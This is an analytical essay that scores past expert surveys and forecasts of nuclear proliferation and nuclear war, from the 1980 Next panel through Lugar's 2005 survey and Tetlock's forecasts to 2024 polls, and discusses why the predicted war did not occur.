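Naming Israel and South Africa took little foresight. Of the six listed countries that lacked the bomb in 1980, only Pakistan built one. If the panel gave each of the six a 70% chance, its average Brier score would be (0.3² + 5 × 0.7²) / 6, or 0.42. A forecast of 50% for every country would have scored 0.25, and a forecast of 20% would have scored 0.14. In the panel's favour, no country outside its list acquired nuclear weapons in the 1980s.

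The panel also picked more plausible candidates than McNamara did in 1963. His list included many rich countries that had reactors but little interest in a bomb, whereas all eight governments on the 1980 list had at least explored building one. But the experts wrongly expected most of those efforts to succeed. Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in June 1981, and Iraq still needed years of secret work to build a weapon when the Gulf War began in 1991. Argentina and Brazil returned to civilian rule in the 1980s and agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear sites.

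The panel also predicted, wrongly, that more than twice as many countries would have the bomb in the 1990s as in 1980. They probably added the eight to the six that had tested one by 1980, which gives fourteen. The number at the end of 1990 was nine, including Israel, South Africa and Pakistan. Even counting Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, the total never exceeded twelve, and by the end of the decade it was eight.

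### The panel's view of war

The experts judged a nuclear war unlikely over the next five years, but thought the danger was growing and would keep growing between 1985 and 1989. They said it could double in the 1990s because many more countries would have the bomb. There was no nuclear war from 1980 to 1985, which is consistent with their low estimate and with almost any other low estimate.

The panel's timing looks poor. Historians usually place the most dangerous moments of the 1980s in 1983, the year of Petrov's false alarm. During the years when the panel expected more danger, Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and, in 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that abolished their intermediate-range missiles. The panel expected the danger to rise further in the 1990s because it thought the number of nuclear states would double, which did not happen.

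The panel thought Israel and the Arab countries would probably fight the first nuclear war, and that Israel would win but suffer a terrible loss of life. It considered this war almost two and a half times as likely as one between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two chances could have been 50% and 20%, or 5% and 2%, so the fact that neither war happened does not establish whether the panel was too pessimistic.

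### Other surveys of the 1980s

Few expert surveys from the 1980s seem to have asked for probabilities or dates. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier polls of specialists, and the oldest it lists is Tetlock's from 1988.

Lay opinion is easier to find than expert opinion. The Harvard Crimson's *Nuclear War Poll* asked 182 undergraduates in 1981 whether there would be a nuclear war in their lifetime, and 39% said yes. Nearly half of those expected it within ten years, and another 42% within ten to twenty-five. About 35% of all the students expected a nuclear war by 2006, but only about 8% expected one within five years, so most agreed with the *Next* panel about the near future. These figures are shares of students and cannot be read as probabilities of war, because a student who thought the chance of war was 40% would have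 answered no.

Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, finds that Americans' expectations of nuclear war peaked in 1982. They were already falling in late 1983, when about 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack.

### The Lugar survey of 2005

Richard Lugar, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 security specialists in late 2004 and early 2005. The 85 who replied included the former defense secretary William Cohen and the strategist Lawrence Freedman. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar 2005) reports their estimates of the chance of "an attack involving a nuclear explosion" anywhere in the world and of how many more countries would acquire nuclear weapons. The forecast periods have all ended.

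| Question | Median answer | Average answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack within 5 years | 10% | 16.4% | None |
| Nuclear attack within 10 years | 20% | 29.2% | None |
| New nuclear states within 5 years | 2 | 1.8 | 1 at most |
| New nuclear states within 10 years | 4 | 4.0 | 1 at most |
| New nuclear states within 20 years | 6 | 7.5 | 1 at most |

The only possible new nuclear state is North Korea, which tested its first weapon in 2006. It had announced in February 2005 that it already had nuclear weapons. If that was true, the correct answer to the last three questions was zero.

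The forecasts of an attack did not do badly. The median forecast, a 20% chance within ten years, has a Brier score of 0.04 and a log score of 0.22. But four respondents said 100%, so their log scores are infinite.

The proliferation forecasts were much worse. On the ten-year question, 69 of the 77 respondents (about 90%) expected at least two new nuclear states, as did 60 of the 63 (about 95%) on the twenty-year question. All of these forecasts were too high.

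Many respondents may have based their forecasts on the same assumption, that Iran would get nuclear weapons. One wrote that if it did, the non-proliferation regime would "almost certainly collapse". Another expected an Iranian programme to speed up similar efforts in Egypt, Syria, Saudi Arabia and Algeria. Someone who believed this could predict five new nuclear states, including Iran, and would be wrong about all five if Iran did not get nuclear weapons.

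Lugar also asked about major terrorist attacks with biological weapons, chemical weapons and dirty bombs, which spread radioactive material with ordinary explosives. The ten-year medians were 20%, 15% and 40%. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, found that none of the attacks had occurred. (The Syrian government's sarin attack of 2013 killed hundreds of people, but the question was about terrorists.)

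Lugar put the combined risk of any of the four kinds of attack at up to 50% over five years and up to 70% over ten. Booker and colleagues could not reproduce these numbers from the experts' average or median estimates. Compounding the medians as if the attacks were independent gives 48% and 67%, which is close, but Lugar had warned against that calculation. If the ten-year figure was right, the chance of a decade with none of the four was about one in three. The experts may have been somewhat too pessimistic about attacks, but moderate luck could also explain the outcome.

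The sample leaned towards people concerned about proliferation. Lugar chose respondents whose opinions he valued, and he wanted to draw attention to the issue. Almost four-fifths of respondents thought their country spent too little on preventing proliferation, and none thought it spent too much. Carl Bialik of *The Wall Street Journal*, whom Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) quote in an appendix to the same report, argued at the time that arms experts tend to overstate risk because greater danger makes their expertise more valuable. That motive is plausible, but how much it affected anyone's answers is unknown.

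Some people answer 50% when they mean that they have no idea, which may also have pushed the averages up. Across the eight questions about attacks, about 12% of answers were between 50% and 59%, compared with about 4% in each of the neighbouring ranges. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, points out that the ten-year answers on nuclear attack ranged from 0 to 100%, and concludes that there was no consensus at all.

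Lugar had cautioned that this was not a scientific poll of security experts. Many who cited it left out that caution, and some misstated the result. The Bellona Foundation, an environmental group, ran a headline giving a 70% chance of "a nuclear terrorist act", but Lugar's 70% covered every kind of attack he had asked about.

### The polls of 2015 and 2024

Ten years later, the think tank Project for Study of the 21st Century (PS21) asked 50 national security experts about possible wars. Its director, Peter Apps, called this "the first survey we know of like this", apparently unaware of Lugar's. Overall, the experts put the chance of a nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War, which killed roughly 80 million people, at 6.8%. PS21 gave the period as 20 years in some places, including *Is the risk of nuclear war rising* (2015), and 25 years in another, so the forecast runs to either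 2035 or 2040.

PS21's 6.8% is much lower than Lugar's 20%, but a nuclear war could destroy several cities without killing the 80 million people specified in PS21's question. PS21 also asked about eight smaller possibilities over 20 years. The experts gave a 17% chance that a terrorist group or other non-state actor would detonate a nuclear device and a 9% chance of a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan. They put the chance of nuclear use at 6% in a conflict with Iran, 6% in one between North Korea and the United States, and 4% in one between Russia and NATO. For three other pairs of countries, they put the chance at 1% or 2%.

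If these eight events were independent, the chance of at least one in 20 years would be 39%, or about 22% per decade, which is almost the same as the median in Lugar's survey. The combined chance could be lower because the wars are probably positively correlated, but it could not be below 17%, the highest of the eight individual probabilities.

Part of the PS21 poll can already be checked against events. The experts gave a 40% chance that India and Pakistan would fight and a 9% chance of a nuclear exchange between them, which implies that about 22% of such conflicts would go nuclear. For a conflict between Iran and the United States, Israel or the Gulf states, they gave a 27% chance of fighting and a 6% chance of nuclear use, which implies the same 22%. Israel and the United States have since attacked Iran. India and Pakistan fought in May 2025, though so briefly that one could dispute whether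 it counts. Neither conflict has involved nuclear use. On the experts' figures, the chance that both would stay non-nuclear was about 60%.

Williams and colleagues ran a more careful survey in 2024 for the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. They recruited 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. The median participant spent nine hours on two questionnaires and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation. The main question was how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least ten million people before 2045. The median answer was 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters, while a sample of the American public gave 10%.

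The experts also gave a median 25% chance that Iran would acquire nuclear weapons by 2030, and thought that if it did, the risk of a catastrophe would rise by half. They gave the same chance to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030, which they expected to roughly double the risk. They considered violent conflict between Russia and NATO less likely, at 5%, but thought it would triple the risk.

If no such catastrophe occurs by 2045, that would be only slight evidence for the superforecasters' figure over the experts'. The estimates for Iran and Taiwan will be a better test, because their deadlines are close and the probabilities are far from zero.

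The most recent large poll used a less precise question. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, surveyed 447 strategists and foresight specialists from 72 countries in November and December 2025 (*Global Foresight 2036*). Of these, 40% expected another world war within ten years (*Welcome to 2036*, 2026), the same share as in the earlier survey (*Welcome to 2035*, 2025). In that earlier survey, about 48% expected some country to use nuclear weapons if a larger conflict broke out, according to the news story *Global war fears rising among security experts*.

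These figures are again shares of respondents, not probabilities. If everyone who foresaw a world war thought it at least 50% likely and everyone else thought it less likely, the average probability could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. The respondents were also mostly generalists, so their answers don't show how the opinions that Williams and colleagues measured had changed.

### Whether experts have become less pessimistic

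Converting each forecast into a constant yearly chance, by working backwards from the cumulative-risk formula, makes polls with different deadlines easier to compare. Rethink Priorities (2019) did this for several surveys, including a 2008 poll by Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and 2018 forecasts by Good Judgment Inc., a company that employs superforecasters.

| Poll | Event | Chance per year |
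|---|---|---|
| Lugar, 2005 | Any nuclear attack | 2.2% |
| Future of Humanity Institute, 2008 | Nuclear wars kill at least 1 million | 0.39% |
| PS21, 2015 | A nuclear war kills more than about 80 million | 0.28% to 0.35% |
| Good Judgment Inc., 2018 | A state's nuclear attack kills at least one person | 0.40% |
| Experts, 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million | 0.26% |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million | 0.05% |

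The estimates in the table fall after 2005 mostly because the question changed, rather than because experts became less worried. Lugar asked about any nuclear attack, while most later pollsters asked about wars with millions of deaths. Specialists in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave an even lower rate, about 0.1% a year, for a war that would kill a tenth of humanity.

The few estimates that cover similar events do not show a steady decline in the expected risk. The experts Tetlock asked in 1997 gave a median of 29% for nuclear use within 50 years, or 0.68% a year. Eight years later, Lugar's respondents put the annual risk about three times as high. By then the attacks of September 2001 had made terrorism the main worry, and 79% of Lugar's respondents thought terrorists were more likely than a government to carry out a nuclear attack. Good Judgment's figure is lower, but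 it comes from superforecasters and excludes attacks by terrorists.

Experts polled in 2015 and 2024 gave nearly the same estimates for very large wars. The 2024 experts were arguably a little calmer, because they were estimating the chance of a war that kills ten million people, which is more likely than the war killing 80 million in the 2015 poll. But such a small difference could easily come from who was on each panel. Individual forecasters can disagree by far more. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes eight forecasters with excellent records who estimated, in March 2022, the chance of dying in a Russian nuclear strike on London within a month. Their highest estimate was about four million times their lowest.

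Expectations of proliferation have fallen more clearly. In 1980, the *Next* panel expected six countries without the bomb to have it within ten years, and one did. In 2005, Lugar's median respondent expected four, and at most one did.

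## The expert forecasts of 1988 and 1997, scored in 2022

In 1988 and again in 1997, Philip Tetlock asked a group of specialists and generalists how likely each of 21 candidates was to become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. He and his colleagues scored the answers in 2022, when the last of these periods ended. These answers are easier to score than those of the *Next* panel of 1980, which named the countries it expected to get the bomb, or Lugar's respondents in 2005, who guessed how many there would be.

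Researchers have rarely managed to score forecasts this old. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that many past predictions were too vague to check, gave no probabilities, or had no simple baseline for comparison. It also quotes Tetlock's earlier conclusion that there was no evidence anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". Open Philanthropy later helped pay for the 2022 analysis.

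### How Tetlock collected the forecasts

The long-range questions were a minor part of Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* project, which mostly asked about the next one to five years. Thirteen people answered them in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Four of the 13 counted as proliferation experts because they said a good portion of their career had involved nuclear weapons, nuclear strategy or proliferation. Eleven of the 34 counted as experts because they rated themselves 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, which Tetlock told them to do only if they had written articles or other analysis on the topic. The rest were highly educated people from other fields.

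Tetlock chose governments that had a weapons programme, had abandoned one, or could plausibly build a bomb if they wanted to. The 1988 and 1997 lists both included Pakistan, North Korea, Iran, Iraq, Libya, Germany, Japan and Sweden, and a single entry for terrorists and other non-state groups. India and Israel were only on the 1988 list, and Ukraine and Kazakhstan were only on the 1997 list.

Some entries are odd because a country counted as nuclear only after an official declaration and a verifiable test. India had already tested in 1974, so the question was whether it would stop calling its explosion peaceful and openly build an arsenal. South Africa counts as never having gone nuclear, although it had working bombs in 1988.

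Participants chose probabilities from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Tetlock told them to round down to zero if they thought an event was closer to impossible than to 10%. He promised them anonymity so that they would not have to fear embarrassment. Most finished the proliferation questions in about an hour, or roughly a minute per answer.

Three countries met the standard: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists and India was on one, so 5 of the 42 entries, or 12%, came true within 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues judge the 25-year forecasts against this base rate.

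### How well they predicted new nuclear states

The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The "No change" column shows what a forecaster would have scored by answering zero for every country.

| Period | Share that came true | No change | Others | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

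Across all three periods, the experts' average error was 0.034 and the others' was 0.057. Over 25 years, the experts' error was less than half that of someone who answered zero every time. They also beat a forecaster who knew the base rate in advance and gave every country the same 12%. Over five years almost nothing happened, so they could do no better than someone who predicted no change.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), a reply to three commentators, gives the average 25-year forecast for each country, combining the answers from 1988 and 1997.

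| Country | Experts | Others | Declared and tested by the deadline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75% | 54% | Yes, in 1998 |
| North Korea | 72% | 52% | Yes, in 2006 |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | Yes, in 1998 |
| Iran | 52% | 46% | No |
| Iraq | 37% | 49% | No |
| Saudi Arabia | 6% | 14% | No |
| Germany | 6% | 5% | No |
| Japan | 5% | 10% | No |
| South Korea | 5% | 10% | No |
| Egypt | 4% | 8% | No |
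| Taiwan | 1% | 7% | No |
| Twelve other candidates (average) | 4% | 8% | No |

Added up, the probabilities imply that the experts expected about 3.8 new nuclear powers and the others 4.0. The actual number was three. The experts assigned 2.18 of their total to the three countries that went on to test, while the others assigned only 1.57 of theirs to those countries and spread the rest more widely.

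Both groups were too pessimistic over 25 years. The experts' probabilities were on average 4 percentage points too high, and the others' were 6 points too high. The experts' error is small enough that chance could explain it. Over ten years, neither group overestimated.

The groups differed more when they committed themselves to a prediction. Of the experts' 66 forecasts above 50%, 15 (23%) were false alarms, compared with 37 of 83 (45%) for the others. Given the averages in the table, many of these false alarms probably concerned Iran and Iraq. The experts also missed less often. When a country did go nuclear within the period, they had given it more than 50% in 51 of 75 forecasts, compared with 46 of 160 for the others. In another 49 of those 160, the others had answered exactly 50%. As in Lugar's survey, some may have meant that they had no idea.

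In a random pairing of a country that went nuclear with one that did not, the experts' 25-year forecasts would give the higher probability to the country that went nuclear about 97% of the time, and the other forecasters' would do so about 89% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Over five years, the figures were 98% for the experts and 93% for the others. Averaging a group's answers also produced better forecasts than most of its members made alone.

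### Why the experts did better

Poast, in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, suggests that outsiders underestimate how difficult it is to build a nuclear weapon. That would explain why outsiders gave South Korea and Japan twice the probability that experts did, though both countries had enough engineers. But it doesn't explain why outsiders gave lower probabilities than experts to Pakistan and North Korea, which were poorer and found the work harder.

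Solingen (2024), in *Nuclear cascades or more of the same?*, offers a second explanation, which fits both halves of the pattern. As Tetlock and colleagues summarise her argument, many scholars of the time thought that states in a lawless world must protect themselves and that they sooner or later stop trusting their protectors. On this theory, any capable state with a dangerous neighbour should eventually want the bomb. The theory pointed to Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Iran, Egypt, Iraq and Saudi Arabia, but none of these eight countries acquired nuclear weapons. The generalists gave higher probabilities than the experts to all of them except Germany and Iran, for which the two groups' probabilities were close.

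One participant in 1997 explained their forecasts by writing that "many states can build the bomb but powerful forces deter them". The participant worried most about South Asia and North Korea, where they thought nationalism was stronger than international sanctions. They judged that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. North Korea held its first test nine years later. The participant was least sure about the Middle East, because Iran, Iraq and perhaps Libya and Syria had the means, but Israel and the United States were watching them. Tetlock and colleagues judge from the pattern of answers that most of the proliferation experts reasoned this way. The American intelligence agencies had reasoned similarly in June 1963.

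Tetlock and colleagues think a checklist of four questions might reproduce most of the experts' answers: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it feels its existence is threatened, whether an alliance or treaty could reassure it, and whether sanctions, force or aid could persuade it to stop. They have not yet tested whether generalists with such a checklist would be as accurate as experts.

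Knowing a subject did not always help. In 1997 Tetlock also asked the 34 participants about 40 possible changes of national borders, nine of which had happened by 2022. The nine participants who specialised in secession and border disputes scored 0.097 on average, and the rest scored 0.092. Treisman (2024), in *What is predictable?*, attributes the difference between nuclear and border forecasts to what he calls causal regularity. A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a bomb, and an expert can look for them, whereas borders change for too many different reasons for an expert to do the same.

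The proliferation experts raised fewer false alarms than the generalists, and the border experts gave probabilities that were slightly too low. Tetlock and colleagues had expected experts in both fields to exaggerate the dangers they study, since alarm makes specialists look more important. The same people who expected a little too much proliferation expected too little border change, so they were not pessimistic about everything. But they answered anonymously, so they had less to gain from alarm than someone speaking in public.

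### How these forecasts compare with the famous ones

Kennedy's lowest figure for new nuclear states by 1975 was almost four times too high. The 1988 and 1997 groups' forecasts were about 30% too high over a period twice as long. The reasoning Solingen attributes to the generalists would suggest a forecast like Kennedy's, but even the generalists expected only about four new nuclear powers in 25 years.

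These forecasts suggest that ordinary specialists, when asked for a probability for each country and with no policy to defend, were moderately wrong about the total and mostly right about which countries to watch. The famous quotations, read alone, give the impression that people who worried about proliferation were wildly wrong.

Careful questioning alone doesn't explain this, because Lugar's survey was also systematic and its proliferation forecasts were much too high. But Lugar asked for a total, so respondents could say "four" without deciding which four. Having to give a probability for Egypt, then Japan, then Sweden may make people notice how unlikely each one is. Lugar's respondents also had a harder decade to forecast, because by 2005 India and Pakistan had already declared themselves nuclear powers, and North Korea was the only obvious candidate close to a test.

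### The forecasts of nuclear use

In 1997 Tetlock also asked how likely nuclear use was within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years, not counting a warning shot. The last two columns below use the cumulative-risk formula to convert the average answers into constant yearly chances.

| Period from 1997 | Experts | Others | Experts, per year | Others, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
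| 25 years | 11% | 18% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

These probabilities are far from the certainty that Snow and Morgenthau expressed. Even the more worried group put the chance of reaching 2022 without nuclear use at more than 80% on average.

The experts' averages are close to what a steady risk of 0.5% a year would produce. The others' averages imply a risk that falls by more than half after the first decade. This looks like the common failure to add up risk over time, but disagreement within the group can produce the same pattern. Suppose half of a group thinks nuclear use is impossible and the other half thinks the chance is 26% per decade. Their average for ten years is 13%. Over a century, the worried half would put the chance at 95%, and the group's average would be about 48%, not far above the 42% that Tetlock's generalists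 gave.

No one used a nuclear weapon in those 25 years, so the experts scored better, averaging a Brier score of 0.01 over the two finished periods compared with 0.06 for the others. This is only weak evidence that they understood the danger better, because their 25-year forecast put the probability of peace at 89% and the others' put it at 82%.

The difference between the groups is uncertain. If experts and others thought alike, a gap as large as the one between 5% and 13% in the ten-year forecasts would arise by chance about 3% of the time. For the 25-year forecasts, the probability is 16%, too high to rule out chance.

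Good scores so far also do not help anyone choose between forecasts for the rest of the century, because the group with the better record gave almost the same answers as the other group for 2047 and 2097.

### Scoring the forecasts against imagined histories

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that a single run of history is a poor test. The true chance of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 might have been 5% a year or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, there would have been about a 28% chance of going 25 years without a nuclear war.

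They therefore recalculated the scores for histories that did not happen. With the proliferation forecasts, they first asked which other outcomes would have been at least moderately plausible, and found only one, an Iranian bomb. If Iran had become a nuclear state in 2008, the experts' advantage would have grown slightly, because they had given Iran the higher probability. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had followed, both groups would have scored much worse, but the experts would have kept most of their advantage. (In their later reply the researchers say that a chain reaction through the Arab world and beyond would quickly erase it. Their own test suggests that it would take more than those four countries.)

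A nuclear war would have changed the result much more. The table gives each group's average score on its 10-year and 25-year forecasts of nuclear use.

| History | Brier, experts | Brier, others | Log, experts | Log, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear war by 2022 (what happened) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Nuclear war between 2007 and 2022 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 1.45 | 1.29 |
| Nuclear war between 1997 and 2007 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 3.21 | 2.63 |

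A war in 2004 would have given both the ten-year and 25-year forecasts bad scores. The experts had put the chance of war at 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, so a typical expert would have scored (0.95² + 0.89²) / 2, or 0.85. A war in 2015 would have hurt only the 25-year forecast, and the ten-year one would still have scored almost perfectly. In both cases the experts would have scored worse than the generalists, clearly after a war in 2004 and narrowly after one in 2015.

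Tetlock and colleagues call this a cautionary tale. Experts who are less worried about a danger than other people will score worse than them if disaster suddenly strikes. This follows from how scoring works, so further research could not show otherwise. Under the Brier score, an early war would have worsened the experts' results, relative to the others', by a little over twice as much as peace improved them. Under the log score, it would have worsened them by almost five times as much. For this reason, the researchers recommend the log score for rare catastrophes, so that forecasters have as strong a motive as everyone else not to miss one.

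### The views behind the forecasts

In 1997 Tetlock also asked all 34 participants how close the United States and the Soviet Union had come to nuclear war, how often they had come very close, and whether they saw nuclear deterrence as fragile or robust. He used "fragile" to mean that human irrationality or chance could easily break deterrence, and "robust" to mean that clear communication, tight control of the weapons and the threat of mutual destruction could make it reliable.

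People who thought deterrence fragile gave higher probabilities of nuclear use. The correlation was 0.55 for the ten-year forecasts and 0.77 for the hundred-year ones, so views on fragility account for about 59% of the variation in the hundred-year forecasts. They also counted many more occasions during the Cold War when the superpowers had nearly fought, with a correlation of 0.79.

This suggests that people who disagreed about the next century also disagreed about the previous fifty years, about which historians can at least gather evidence. It does not show that a theory of deterrence produced the forecasts, because someone who fears a nuclear war for any reason is likely to call deterrence fragile on a questionnaire and may see more close calls in the past.

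The experts and the generalists had about the same confidence in deterrence, averaging 4.8 and 4.7 on a scale from 1 (extremely fragile) to 9 (extremely robust). The two groups also remembered about the same number of close calls. A more optimistic view of deterrence or of the Cold War therefore does not seem to explain why the experts were less worried about the next ten years.

Some participants thought world politics was changing so deeply that the old contest for power was losing its importance, and others thought the contest would go on as before. Those who expected it to go on gave lower probabilities of nuclear use, a result the researchers had not expected.

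Forecasts of proliferation, by contrast, had zero correlation with belief in fragile deterrence, and people who expected more countries to get the bomb did not expect nuclear war to be noticeably more likely. Snow and the *Next* panel had treated the two dangers as almost the same, reasoning that more nuclear states meant more chances of an explosion. Tetlock's participants seem to have separated them. The researchers raise the possibility that only people who believe both that deterrence is fragile and that the bomb will spread become especially worried about war, but their sample was too small to check this.

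Forecasters who thought deterrence was robust also scored better on nuclear use, but this follows almost automatically from the outcome. They gave lower probabilities of use, and no nuclear weapon was used. If the imagined war of 2004 had happened, they would have scored worse than the others.

### How much weight the study can carry

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the long-range questions were never a priority, that the measure of expertise was crude and that the participants were in a hurry. About 7% of the questions went unanswered, and as few as three experts answered some questions in 1988.

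The eleven-point scale was badly suited to rare events. Across the questions on proliferation and borders, 65% of all answers were zero, and participants complained that they could not give a probability between 0 and 10%. Many of those zeros must stand for chances of 1% to 4%. If two-thirds of the answers about 21 countries were zeros that meant 3%, the expected number of new nuclear powers would rise by about 0.4, making the forecasts somewhat more pessimistic than they look. Some answers of 10% may have meant 6%, which would lower the expected number. For the log scores, the researchers had to replace every zero with 1% to avoid infinite penalties.

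The researchers picked subjects that change slowly, to give long-range forecasters what they call a sporting chance. They also left out countries such as Iceland and Fiji, since including them would have made everyone look more accurate. Tetlock and colleagues report that the experts kept their advantage when only the hard cases were scored, either the three countries that tested nuclear weapons or a longer list with Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya. This is their answer to sceptics who might say that anyone who read a good newspaper could dismiss Sweden or Nigeria.

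Poast objects to yes-or-no forecasts because a good theory specifies what will happen under which conditions, and these forecasts leave the conditions out. Tetlock and colleagues give an example that supports him. One forecaster might give North Korea a 20% chance of surviving for ten years and, if it survived, a 90% chance of building a bomb. Another might reverse those probabilities. Both would forecast an 18% chance that North Korea would survive and build a bomb, though at least one of them was badly wrong about the country.

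The small number of events is a more serious problem than the small number of experts. The researchers treat each combination of a country, a list and a period as a separate question, for a total of 126, but all ten that came true concern India, Pakistan and North Korea. They reply that a decision-maker who acted on every expert five-year forecast of 30% or more would have identified 82% of the coming nuclear powers. The only country that met the standard within five years was Pakistan, on the 1997 list, so the 82% means that nine of eleven experts gave Pakistan at least 30%.

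Even those three events were not independent. India tested in May 1998, less than two months after a new government took office, and Pakistan tested later that month in response. If India had waited, Pakistan probably would have too, and the count would have been one, against the 3.8 nuclear powers the experts expected. Both countries would still have had the means to make weapons, but the forecasts would have looked about as pessimistic as Lugar's.

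Most of these forecasts were made after the Cold War ended. Only the thirteen participants of 1988 answered earlier, and by then anyone in the field could see that Kennedy's fears had not come true. The study therefore cannot show what a similar survey would have found in 1960, when Snow gave his speech. The nearest equivalent is the American agencies' secret estimate of June 1963, which, on a rough reading of its wording, was only slightly too high.

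## Why the predicted war did not come

The forecasts of nuclear war that look worst today were confident, and most were part of an argument for changing course. Snow used his certainty of disaster to argue for a test ban, and Russell used his three possibilities to argue for world government. Both gave deadlines that many in their audiences could expect to live to see. Morgenthau, by contrast, didn't propose a remedy or give a date.

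Experts made this mistake too, including Kahn and Morgenthau, who studied war for a living. The scientists on Franck's committee predicted the Soviet bomb much more accurately than they predicted war. Orwell, a novelist, came closer than any of them to predicting the restraint that followed. Snow's and Kahn's forecasts are slightly more defensible because they were conditional, which arguably makes them void rather than false.

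The clearest difference is that survey respondents gave probabilities well short of certainty. The median respondent in Lugar's survey gave a nuclear attack a 20% chance within ten years, and Tetlock's experts gave nuclear use an 11% chance within 25. Neither figure looks unreasonable today. People answering a questionnaire had less reason to present a serious worry as a certainty.

How badly the confident forecasters misjudged the danger depends on why there was no war. The U.S. Intellectual History Blog's *A Dog That Didn't Bark* (2020) lists luck, sometimes skilful diplomacy, informal rules and deterrence among the likely reasons, and says historians probably don't agree on the answer. Most accounts stress either that governments prevented a war that was otherwise likely, that the world was lucky, or that the danger was never great.

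### Prevention

In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), the political scientist Robert Jervis attributed the superpowers' caution to three features of an all-out nuclear war. It would destroy far more than any earlier war, it would destroy both sides, and it could do so within days or even hours.

Countries have often been right to fight wars that left them worse off than before. Britain and France did not gain from the Second World War, Jervis notes, but they ended it better off than if the Nazis had won. An all-out nuclear war would leave both sides worse off than making the concessions needed to avoid it. A conventional war also takes a long time to do enormous damage, so either side can ask for terms when its losses become unbearable, but leaders in a nuclear war could not count on having that time.

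Leaders are also careful before any fighting starts, because a crisis might escalate even if neither side wants it to. The strategist Thomas Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". Jervis argues that governments therefore provoke a serious confrontation only when they have very strong reasons.

The superpowers also learned to keep their armies apart. As the U.S. Intellectual History Blog describes, they fought through allies, and when one of them sent its own troops to war, as the United States did in Vietnam and the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan, the other avoided meeting them in battle. (Soviet pilots did fight Americans over Korea, but neither government admitted it at the time.)

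If prevention explains the peace, Snow and Russell were right that the danger was serious but failed to foresee how governments would respond to it. Their remedies may still have been wrong. Jervis attributes the peace mostly to the threat of retaliation, which depended on the weapons that Snow wanted to restrict and Russell wanted to hand to a world government.

Deterrence and arms control may also deserve less credit than their supporters give them. In *How Dangerous?*, the historian Francis Gavin (2020) argues that the crises over Berlin and Cuba would have been unlikely in a world without nuclear weapons. If so, the weapons made leaders cautious in crises that the weapons had helped to cause. Gavin also suggests, as an idea for historians to test in the archives, that the SALT agreements may have done some harm. There is evidence that they angered the Soviet military, which may have led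 it to deploy new SS-20 missiles, and they made European governments doubt American protection.

### Luck

The Cuban missile crisis is the main evidence that the world was lucky. In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade while his advisers debated air strikes and an invasion. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. In return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and, secretly, to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

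Several things went wrong the day before the settlement. A Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace because of a navigational error, and Kennedy responded that there was "always some so-and-so who doesn't get the word". American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, apparently without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some later accounts, the captain wanted to fire it and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

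In *CMC at 60*, Hellman (2022) estimates that a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis has a more than 10% chance of becoming a full-scale nuclear war, and thinks humanity would have little chance of surviving ten such crises. If the chance were exactly 10% each time, the probability of getting through all ten without a full-scale nuclear war would be 35%. At 20% each, it would be 11%. Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban crisis at between one in three and even, according to his aide Theodore Sorensen.

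Mueller thinks the crisis was much less dangerous. He wrote in 1988 that the two governments settled it at a rather low level of escalation, and that memories of the two world wars seem to have affected Khrushchev as much as the prospect of nuclear war did. Jervis also observes that the crisis looked more like a compromise as historians learned more about it, because Kennedy was unwilling to push the Soviets as hard as he could if that meant using force.

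This evidence suggests that neither leader was close to choosing war. It is less reassuring about the submarine, which was out of contact with Moscow. A nuclear torpedo fired at a destroyer would have been the first nuclear attack since Nagasaki, even if full-scale war had not followed.

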